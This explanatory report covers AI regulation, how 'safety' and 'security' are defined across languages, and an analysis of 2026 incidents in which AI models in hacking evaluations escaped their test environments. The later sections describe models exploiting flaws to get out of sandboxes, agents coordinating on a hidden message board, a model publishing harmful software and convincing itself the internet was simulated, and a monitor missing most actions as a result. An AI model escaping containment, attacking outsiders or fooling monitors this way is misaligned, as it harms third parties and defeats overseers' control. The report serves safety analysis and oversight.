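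Barrett and colleagues did not cover groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves or arrangements with no single controller. They did not try to solve alignment, and they say it is an open question whether their framework applies to AI far more capable than people. STPA analysts have studied companies in which one chief executive controls thousands of employees who collectively know far more than the executive, but an AI might deceive its controller much faster and on a larger scale than employees could. If nobody could control such an AI, a diagram would not help to control it, but the analysis might still be useful if it convinced the designers not to build it.

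The most detailed attempt is by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They reconstructed a typical AI company from public documents and asked what could go wrong when it uses a coding agent internally. The documents describe who can expand the agent's use before an audit, but not who can reduce it or who has the authority to pause the agent. Someone inside each company may well have these powers, but outsiders can't check.

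Delay is another weakness. Carlucci and colleagues mention a 30-minute lag in monitoring. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, so even a correct order to stop it could come too late.

They also used a method called FRAM, which looks for ways that ordinary work can erode safeguards even when nothing has failed. For example, a company may switch to a more capable model overnight but keep monitors tuned for the old one. Reviewers may read the agent's explanation before its code and then check only whether the two match. As the agent writes more of the company's software and tests, its mistakes may become part of the standard that reviewers use to judge its later work.

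None of these problems would show up in a test of the model alone. But Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company, so they could not confirm that any of them happens. They declined to rank the hazards because they had no basis for estimating how likely or severe each one was. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring. The study is most useful as a list of things to ask developers for, such as the time between an alert and a response, or the number of exceptions to permission rules. The researchers suggest that developers publish summaries and give the full figures in confidence to an auditor, which could be a national AI safety institute.

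### Whether to regulate the model, the use or the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare three ways to decide whom a law on advanced AI should cover. Model-based regulation applies to models with certain features, usually a large amount of training computation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, took this approach. The bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released that month, even though it outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding by working through problems before answering. Developers also alter and combine models constantly, so legislators would have to define when a model counts as new.

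Use-based regulation puts duties on whoever uses AI for a particular purpose. It suits Cases A and B, but a user can't do much about deception that began in training. It can also apply too broadly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a small business might have needed one just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

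They prefer entity-based regulation, which covers the companies that develop the most powerful models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can quickly make a sound product risky. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one by one.

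An entity-based law could cover problems that no test of a model would reveal, such as careless storage of valuable algorithms or employees who might sabotage safety systems. It could also require a developer to report regularly on dangerous capabilities in any of its models, including those used only internally, so nobody would have to decide which models were new. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with the system view that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se", but the risks they most want to address, such as deception and help with weapons, are those of the decision view. In effect, they treat the developer as the system. This fits Singhal's argument, since the developer usually knows the most and is best able to intervene.

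One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of dealing with this, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. They think the leading developers would still need to be regulated if that happened, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

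Legislators have not settled on one approach. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counts three US states with laws on developers' safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds broad agreement on duties such as assessing and reducing risk, but disagreement about what to govern. A law can also combine approaches, for example by using the computation behind a company's largest model to decide whether the company is covered, and then regulating all of its risky activities.

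Such a law would not cover the warehouse in Case A or the benefits office in Case B, because neither spends close to $1 billion on AI research. Both still need an authority that understands their work. If the warehouse's robots run on a general-purpose model, that authority will also need the developer's test results, so the law would have to require the developer to share them.

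## Which harms count as safety, and how security differs

A law that makes an authority responsible for AI safety must also specify which harms the authority should prevent. That choice determines whether wrongly refusing applicants, as in Case B, counts as a safety problem or only as grounds for a complaint against the benefits office. It also affects Case D, because a person who wants help with a weapon may be a matter for the police or the security services.

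### Three conceptions of AI safety

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three conceptions of the field of AI safety. The Safety Conception includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce any harm from developing or deploying AI. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field only or mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause. Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and a project belongs to the extent that it applies engineers' methods to AI.

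They defend the Safety Conception, which is broad but excludes research that doesn't aim to reduce harm, such as work on whether an office run by AI would be legitimate or on how AI could help people flourish. They judge each conception by whether it explains what existing research has in common and whether adopting it would help to reduce harm.

On the first standard, they point out that most technical researchers experiment on current models and use much the same methods whether the harm is large or small. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both, so a definition of safety that covered only the bomb-making instructions would split one research problem in two.

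For the second standard, they imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects by how much harm its members expect each to prevent. The second and third choose the same way, but the second considers only projects about future catastrophes and the third only projects that use engineering methods. The two restricted communities will miss some good projects. The first community would not unfairly neglect work on catastrophes, they argue, because its members would still put that work first wherever they expected it to prevent the most harm.

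This second argument is almost true by definition, because the best choice from a long list of projects is never worse than the best choice from part of it, provided that somebody can rank the whole list. But nobody can say with confidence whether a project on human extinction will prevent more harm than one on benefits decisions. Funders who can't compare them may do better with a separate budget for each. The argument is a good reason not to exclude any harm from the definition of AI safety, but a weaker reason for another of the philosophers' recommendations, that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

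Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that many researchers accept the broad definition in principle but use a narrower one in practice. Silva and Oduro (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Whose Safety?*, where they used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

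The definitions account for part of that gap. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on dangers such as misalignment and loss of control. They gave each paper only one label, so a paper on discrimination would usually have counted as ethics. They also observed that most AI developers' own safety frameworks, except NVIDIA's and Cohere's, set no threshold at which discrimination triggers safeguards. That observation depends less on their definitions.

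### Whether engineering leaves out theory and governance

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the Engineering Conception because they think it excludes important work. Their examples include Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence, philosophical work on alignment, and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them.

They are wrong about licensing if "safety engineering" means the system safety that Leveson describes. Her control structures include legislators and regulators, and a licence is a constraint that a regulator enforces. A system safety engineer might complain that no hazard analysis justified a particular computing threshold, but would not say that regulation was outside the discipline. Their objection works better against engineers who deal only with the reliability of parts.

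It is less clear whether Bostrom's argument counts as engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research on badly specified rewards as engineering because it identifies a hazard. Bostrom's claim that machines with very different goals will tend to gather resources also identifies a hazard, and engineers routinely analyse hazards before anything exists to test. His argument can prompt a hazard analysis, but the analysis would also need to specify which machine is involved, what permissions it has and who supervises it.

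The Engineering Conception excludes less than Harding and Kirk-Giannini say, but it does exclude some essential work. A philosopher who asks which values a model should follow, or how to weigh a small chance of extinction against large benefits, is not doing engineering. Engineers still depend on the answers, since under Guide 51 society decides which risks are tolerable.

Perhaps few people hold the strict version. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see a suggestion of it in work by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who wanted an approach broad enough to bring ethics and safety researchers together.

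### How the meaning of "safety" has widened

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) examine how the meaning of "safety" has changed but leave open what it should be. They take the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to broaden in meaning. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later came to include milder acts, such as unrepeated ones, and new settings, such as offices and the internet.

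Their baseline is the familiar definition of safety from safety science, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Harm to health includes physical injury and severe psychological injury, such as trauma.

Fearnley and Habli find that AI researchers and governments have extended this definition downwards, to anxiety, low mood and emotional dependence on chatbots, and outwards, to existential risk, damage to democracy, and injustices such as biased hiring. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) proposes extending it further outwards to include repression by governments.

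Existential risk does not fit this account well. Human extinction would be the worst possible harm to health, so the baseline already covers it. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the ability to create a worthwhile future, which could happen without anyone being injured. These harms are new to safety science, but AI safety, which began with concerns about superintelligence, has always included them. AI safety's broader scope therefore comes partly from its separate origins, not only from the concept of safety expanding. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are also comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular.

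They see two main gains from the wider meaning. Risk assessors look at more of the ways a system can hurt people, including how one harm leads to another. Safety case writers also have to state which harms they mean, for whom they have reduced the risk, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone still has to choose the harms, and Feakins and colleagues note that it is unclear who would do so if a regulator assessed the cases.

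Defining safety broadly also causes disputes and makes the term vague. If every undesirable effect is a safety issue, people can no longer tell from the label what to do about it. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and help workers who have been laid off.

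A vague definition also makes it easier for a developer to present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety, which is called "safetywashing". Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the same word for a developer talking about distant disasters while resisting rules on present harms, which the narrow Catastrophic Conception allows. Developers can exploit either definition, so changing the definition will not solve the problem.

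### Whether the two papers conflict

The two papers mostly address different questions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field of research, while Fearnley and Habli examine what people mean when they call a system safe. In medicine, similarly, a study of cigarette taxes can count as cancer research, but a doctor who tells a patient that they don't have cancer is making a much narrower claim. Someone can therefore welcome research on every harm from AI and still want a safety certificate to cover a short, explicit list of harms.

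Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on bias and on catastrophe to share conferences and teams, but Fearnley and Habli think some separation between disciplines may be worth keeping because it helps to settle who is responsible for what. Clear responsibility should matter more to a legislator, since an authority has to know which cases to take.

A serious harm can also fall outside the remit of the body with "safety" in its name. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, raises the question of whether air pollution is a car safety issue. Exhaust fumes damage health, so they fit Guide 51's definition, yet governments usually have separate rules for crashes and emissions. Similarly, a government could protect the applicants in Case B through an appeals tribunal without settling whether a wrongly refused payment is a safety issue.

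### Accident and adversary

Engineers usually separate safety from security by asking whether anyone means to do harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) do the same in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, defining AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

Their example of sending a message shows why the distinction is useful. Noise on the line may corrupt a message from Alice to Bob, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs, he knows that something has changed. But an attacker can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so to detect deliberate changes Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

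Attackers also change how low a failure rate needs to be. Suppose a chatbot's filter lets through 1 in 10,000 harmful requests. That may be good enough when people make such requests by accident. But someone who tries 10,000 different wordings, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000). An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts.

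Intent is only one way to separate safety from security. *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*; Zhao, 2026), a proposal about Chinese terminology, repeats a rule of thumb from Bloomfield and Rushby that safety concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. Singhal uses a definition from computer security, in which the owner of a system writes a policy that divides the system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a breach is any entry into an unauthorised state.

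The warehouse accident in Case A is a safety matter under all three tests, as long as nobody broke a security rule. The tests produce conflicting results in Cases C and D.

| Test | Case C: an agent breaks into a computer to finish its task | Case D: a model helps a person who wants a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone intend harm? | Safety, because nobody does | Security, because the user does |
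| Which way does the harm go? | Safety for the agent's developer, security for the owner of the computer | Safety, because the model contributes to harm to people outside |
| Did anything enter a state that the owner had prohibited? | Security | Security, if the developer had prohibited such help |

The attacker in Case D does not target the AI system. If the user asks and the model answers, nobody has stolen data, tampered with the model or stopped it from working. The case therefore doesn't fit Lin and colleagues' definition of AI security, although elsewhere they treat deliberate misuse as a security matter. It doesn't fit their definition of safety either, unless "unintended" means unintended by the developer. They accept that misuse often falls where the two fields overlap, and note that the International AI Safety Report counts preventing malicious use as part of safety.

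In Case C the apparent adversary is the model. Lin and colleagues classify misaligned objectives as a safety problem because no person is attacking anything. But the company whose computer the agent enters needs the same passwords, permissions and alarms as it would against a human intruder. The agent's developer also has a security engineer's problem, because an agent searching for a way to finish its task may find a gap that random errors would almost never reach.

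The choice of engineering methods depends less on intent than on whether the source of harm adapts to the safeguards. A worn sensor doesn't adapt, but a fraudster does, and so does an agent that tries another route when one is blocked. Intent still matters when a court decides whether somebody committed a crime.

Singhal takes the policy test further and concludes that AI developers' safety frameworks provide security, not safety. Singhal's reasoning is that society decides which risks are tolerable, while a system's owner decides what its security policy permits, and AI developers set the thresholds in their own frameworks. The complaint about developers judging themselves is fair, but who sets the rules doesn't distinguish safety from security, since governments write the security rules for screening airline passengers.

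Safety and security work also affect each other. An attacker who takes over a car can cause a crash, and Zhao notes that a remote diagnostic connection, added to make a machine safer, can give attackers a way in. Singhal cites a method by William Young and Leveson that, like STPA, starts from unacceptable losses, whatever their cause. For the invoice agent, the loss is money paid into the wrong account. The bank's list of approved accounts prevents it whether the wrong number comes from a typing error or a fraudster.

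Zhao prefers to keep the two analyses separate and have the teams exchange information. A company can do this and still use one list of losses for both. It can estimate the rate of typing errors from past invoices, but it can infer much less from past frauds about what the next fraudster will try.

### Languages with one word for both

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, a paper by the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, says that English is one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security. But having two words doesn't guarantee clarity. French has *sûreté* and *sécurité*, yet nuclear engineers in France use *sûreté* for preventing accidents, while airports there use it for preventing attacks.

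German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security. A longer term often shows which is meant, as in *funktionale Sicherheit* (functional safety) and *Informationssicherheit* (information security). *KI-Sicherheit* can mean either AI safety or AI security, so German engineers often borrow the English words.

The Chinese word *anquan* also covers both safety and security. Zhao, of Wuhan University, proposed in May 2026 that scientists and engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. Chinese diplomats already use *anbao* for arrangements to protect people and institutions. Zhao would not rename existing laws or standards. Authors would cite the official titles and explain their own terms at first use.

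Zhao's best example is a safety case meant to show that a self-driving car has a safeguard for every hazard its engineers identified. An attacker could undermine that case by getting past the signature check on software updates and changing how the car detects objects. If the review documents describe both hazards and attacks as *anquan* problems, reviewers may check the hazard analysis and never ask for evidence about the signature check. The slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" would lose its meaning if a translator used *anquan* for both adjectives.

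The example is hypothetical, and Zhao doesn't measure how often such misunderstandings happen. Zhao admits that the strongest objection is that *anquan* is already fixed in laws, textbooks and professional qualifications, but replies that this makes change more urgent, because the ambiguity also gets into checklists and databases, where no context can resolve it. However, under the proposal *anquan* would mean safety in a new paper and often security in the law that the paper cites, so readers would have to watch for both meanings during a long transition. A second word also wouldn't settle Cases C and D, which are just as hard to classify in English.

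The immediate problem for policy texts is that a translator has to choose between "safety" and "security". TC260, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, used "safety" in the title of its own English text, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a law firm article, uses "security" for the same document. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a legal news item, has "safety" in the headline and "Security" in the first sentence. A reader could easily think that China had published two frameworks.

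The choice can also suggest an emphasis absent from the original. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper, Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, appear in a discussion of how to make AI "more secure", where English speakers would normally say "safer". China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name puts "development" before *anquan* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

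Even a careful translation can mislead readers about what a document covers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from Western ones. A draft Chinese standard, which the Georgetown University research centre CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, supports this. The Chinese word *anquan* appears twice in its full title, translated once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". According to the translators, the draft mainly aims to stop AI from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, hate speech and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. English readers would not expect "safety" or "cybersecurity" to cover political criticism, because it is neither an accident nor an attack on a computer.

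Anyone comparing national policies should therefore compare the harms each text lists and ignore the word in the title. Agreements between governments should also list the risks they cover. If two governments agreed to share information about "AI safety" without listing the risks, the Chinese version could also cover cyberattacks and banned political speech.

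## The 2026 intrusions during model tests, analysed in both ways

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computers during security tests. These intrusions are real examples of Case C, in which an agent breaks into a computer to finish its task. Some of the companies' reports give enough detail to analyse the same facts using both the system view and the decision view.

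### What happened

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. They often use an exercise called capture the flag, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. To measure what the model can do, testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking. The exercise is usually supposed to run without an internet connection.

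OpenAI disclosed its intrusion first, on 21 July. According to Fortune (2026), its models were trying to cheat on a hacking test when they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

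The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and said that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious. The same outside company, Irregular, built all four exercises.

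| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its surroundings | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The internet was a simulation | Time ran out while it was preparing more harmful software |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data from a company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and deleted a user's account | The company was real but part of the exercise | It lost access |
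| An internal research model | Entered an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | The internet was a replica | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an unrelated organisation's machine and read one person's details | The machines belonged to the exercise | It used up its computing allowance |

Meta confirmed a similar intrusion in August, and Fortune reports that Irregular had mistakenly given Meta's model internet access too. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls Meta's statement brief and vague. Google knew in July of three intrusions by its model but disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real (Willison, 2026).

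### The safety engineer's analysis

An engineer using STAMP would look for a safety constraint that nobody enforced. Here the constraint was that nothing in the exercise should be able to reach an outside system. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that the machines had a working connection. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem.

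Each prompt also included the false statement that the model had no internet access, so its process model was wrong from the start. No prompt specified which systems were off limits.

Feedback was poor. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and no person stopped any of them. The earliest intrusion happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

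Some of the exercises had also become impossible. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work. It tried seven more times before the run ended.

Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit and a promise that it would not be penalised for quitting. The model quit in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This is strong evidence for the system view, because a small repair to the exercise was enough to make the model quit, without any change to the model itself. The repair worked less well later in the run, after the model had begun to consider whether the internet was real. From that point, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

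In July, Anthropic judged the intrusions "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a test. McKerchar reached a similar conclusion in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, and argued that long-established security practices still decide the outcome.

### The decision view's analysis

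Anthropic changed its assessment in September and now identifies two failures in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which a model continues its task even when this could cause harm.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the harmful software would not be acceptable if the internet was real. It then wrote that it was fairly confident it was in a simulation. When outside systems installed the software, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

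To measure the bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had seen during the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1% during the run. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies lacked the earlier context, including the false statement about internet access, and because Mythos 5 often didn't comment on whether the system was real.

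A different experiment avoids this problem. Anthropic replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, and added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the connection led to the live internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays.

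The warehouse robot in Case A would have stopped if its sensors had detected the worker. Mythos 5, by contrast, changed what it wrote when it had better evidence, but changed what it did only when the evidence was unmistakable.

A reminder of which systems were in scope also helped, but the effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity made it more likely to continue. Replays can't fully separate this influence from a lasting tendency in the model, because each one starts in the middle of a run that has already gone wrong.

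The problem was different with Opus 4.7, which, when asked during the attack, answered 89% of the time that the company was real but 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

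The research model's case seems the most reassuring because the model stopped by itself, but that may have been luck. In July, Anthropic cited the stop as a reason for cautious optimism. Yet when Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Google's statement that its model stopped all three times is similarly hard to interpret, because Google gave no figures from replays.

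### Whether either remedy would have been enough

Anthropic believes that its four intrusions would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. That seems right, since its models used a connection that was already open. But OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed, so the isolation also has to withstand a model's attempts to get out.

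A more cautious model could also have prevented the harm despite the open connection. Anthropic gave other models the Mythos 5 transcript at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Claude Opus 5 declined to go ahead in every replay, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. But Opus 5 almost never declined at the equivalent point in the research model's run, so a model that is cautious in one situation may not be in another.

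The harm needed both an open connection and a model that would use it to attack outsiders. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 has an open connection, and the model attacks an outsider in 1 of 10 such runs. Harm would then occur in 1 of 10,000 runs (1/1,000 × 1/10), or about 14 of 141,006. Making either open connections or attacks through them ten times rarer would reduce this to about 1.4.

Removing either of the two would have prevented the harm, so it makes little sense to ask which was "the" cause. Proving that the connection was to blame does not show that the model was fine, or vice versa. A court may still need to decide who was at fault, but a company that wants to prevent the next intrusion has to compare the remedies.

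The calculation also assumes that the model has no influence on whether a connection exists, but OpenAI's models created their own. A model can weaken other safeguards too. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

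Isolation is easier to check than a model's tendencies, and it protects against every model that can't break through it. But it protects only the environment where someone has installed it, and many customers' agents need the internet to do their work. It can also make a test less realistic. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute had deliberately given agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools. There was therefore no accidental connection to close when, in a few runs, the agents acted against real people outside their task.

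Training a model to be cautious applies to far more situations, but nobody can yet verify that the model will be cautious in all those it meets. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact figures, partly because the newer models did this only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated.

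### The Tempe crash

Accident investigators have dealt with a similar mixture of causes before. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

The car's radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

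The software identified a bicycle directly ahead and classed the situation as an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to wait for one second in such situations, so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The distracted operator took the wheel almost at the moment of the crash and braked afterwards.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving, so the operator was the last safeguard. When Volvo later simulated the crash with this system switched on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months before the crash, and had no dedicated safety manager.

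The NTSB faulted the operator, traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture and criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. It made recommendations to Uber, the state, the federal road safety agency and an association of state vehicle officials. An attentive operator, Volvo's braking system or better tracking might each have saved Herzberg's life. After the crash, Uber improved the software, removed the one-second wait, kept Volvo's braking system on and put a second operator back in the car.

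Uber's software lost evidence because of a rule that people had written, and an investigator could find that rule. By contrast, Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find one.

Anthropic did find that a decision by its own staff probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other was trained without those tasks and penalised for asking unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now says that removing the tasks was a mistake. Uber made a similar trade-off with its one-second wait, which made the car's ride smoother but its reactions slower.

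An investigation like the NTSB's would have asked about this decision as well as the open connection. Its questions might have included:

- Who was responsible for confirming that the exercises were sealed, and did Anthropic and Irregular each think it was the other?
- Did the same fault cause the intrusions at Anthropic and Meta, and which other companies used Irregular's exercises?
- Who could have stopped a run, and what information would have prompted them to do it?
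- Why did nobody notice the January intrusion for seven months?
- Who compared the two versions of Mythos 5, and could anyone concerned about safety have blocked the release?

METR has asked some questions of this kind, but it depends on the companies' cooperation, whereas the NTSB can legally demand evidence. METR praised OpenAI for sharing data, and its first agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Government bodies have since begun their own inquiries into the AI companies.

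### What the companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes of both kinds. The company paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. A new monitor blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Before each test, testing partners must confirm that the environment is sealed and the exercise has a solution.

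They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the test, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies when somebody has left a connection open, but it works only if the model follows it, and the replays showed that a reminder could quickly lose its effect.

OpenAI made its first changes in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes them to the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, tightened isolation and expanded monitoring. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

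These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The reliability view fits the failed shutdown best, because a safety device didn't do what its specification required.

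OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that a research job's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

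However, the 35 seconds run from when the order was given, so they exclude any delay in raising an alert, which was up to 15 minutes in September.

| Change | Company | View it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Training without live internet access | OpenAI | System |
| Sealed exercises that have a solution | Anthropic | System |
| Live monitors that can block an action or stop a run | Both | System |
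| A faster way to stop a job | OpenAI | System and reliability |
| Limits phrased as instructions | Anthropic | System and decision |
| Fewer training tasks that reward cheating, and more that reward accepting failure | Anthropic | Decision |
| Retraining instead of continuing with the model that escaped in September | OpenAI | Decision |

Most of the changes fit the system view, understandably, since a company can install a barrier in weeks. But OpenAI doesn't treat its barriers as finished. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company's strongest models attacked the new defences and found ways out of hardened machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Each discovery lets engineers close a gap, but a stronger model may find others. Released agents that need the internet can't be cut off from it, so their developers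 have to rely more on monitoring, narrow permissions and the model's own caution.

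## How laws define AI safety, risk and incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their models' intrusions in 2026, but whether any law required them to report the intrusions depends on how the law defines an "incident". Similar definitions determine whether a warehouse or a benefits office has duties under AI law.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act of 2024 defines 68 terms. "Risk" is one of them and has the same meaning as in Guide 51, but the Act doesn't define "safety".

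The Act combines three kinds of regulation that all aim to protect health, safety and fundamental rights but apply under different conditions. It treats an AI system as "high-risk" if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if it helps to make decisions about people in sensitive areas, such as jobs, loans and public benefits. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

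### Safety components

The Act originally defined a safety component as a part that "fulfils a safety function", or whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. Legislators later decided this definition was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed it in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

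In a warehouse, a program that stops a robot when someone is in its way is clearly a safety component. A program that plans the robot's route is meant to save time, but it also counts if a fault could send the robot into people.

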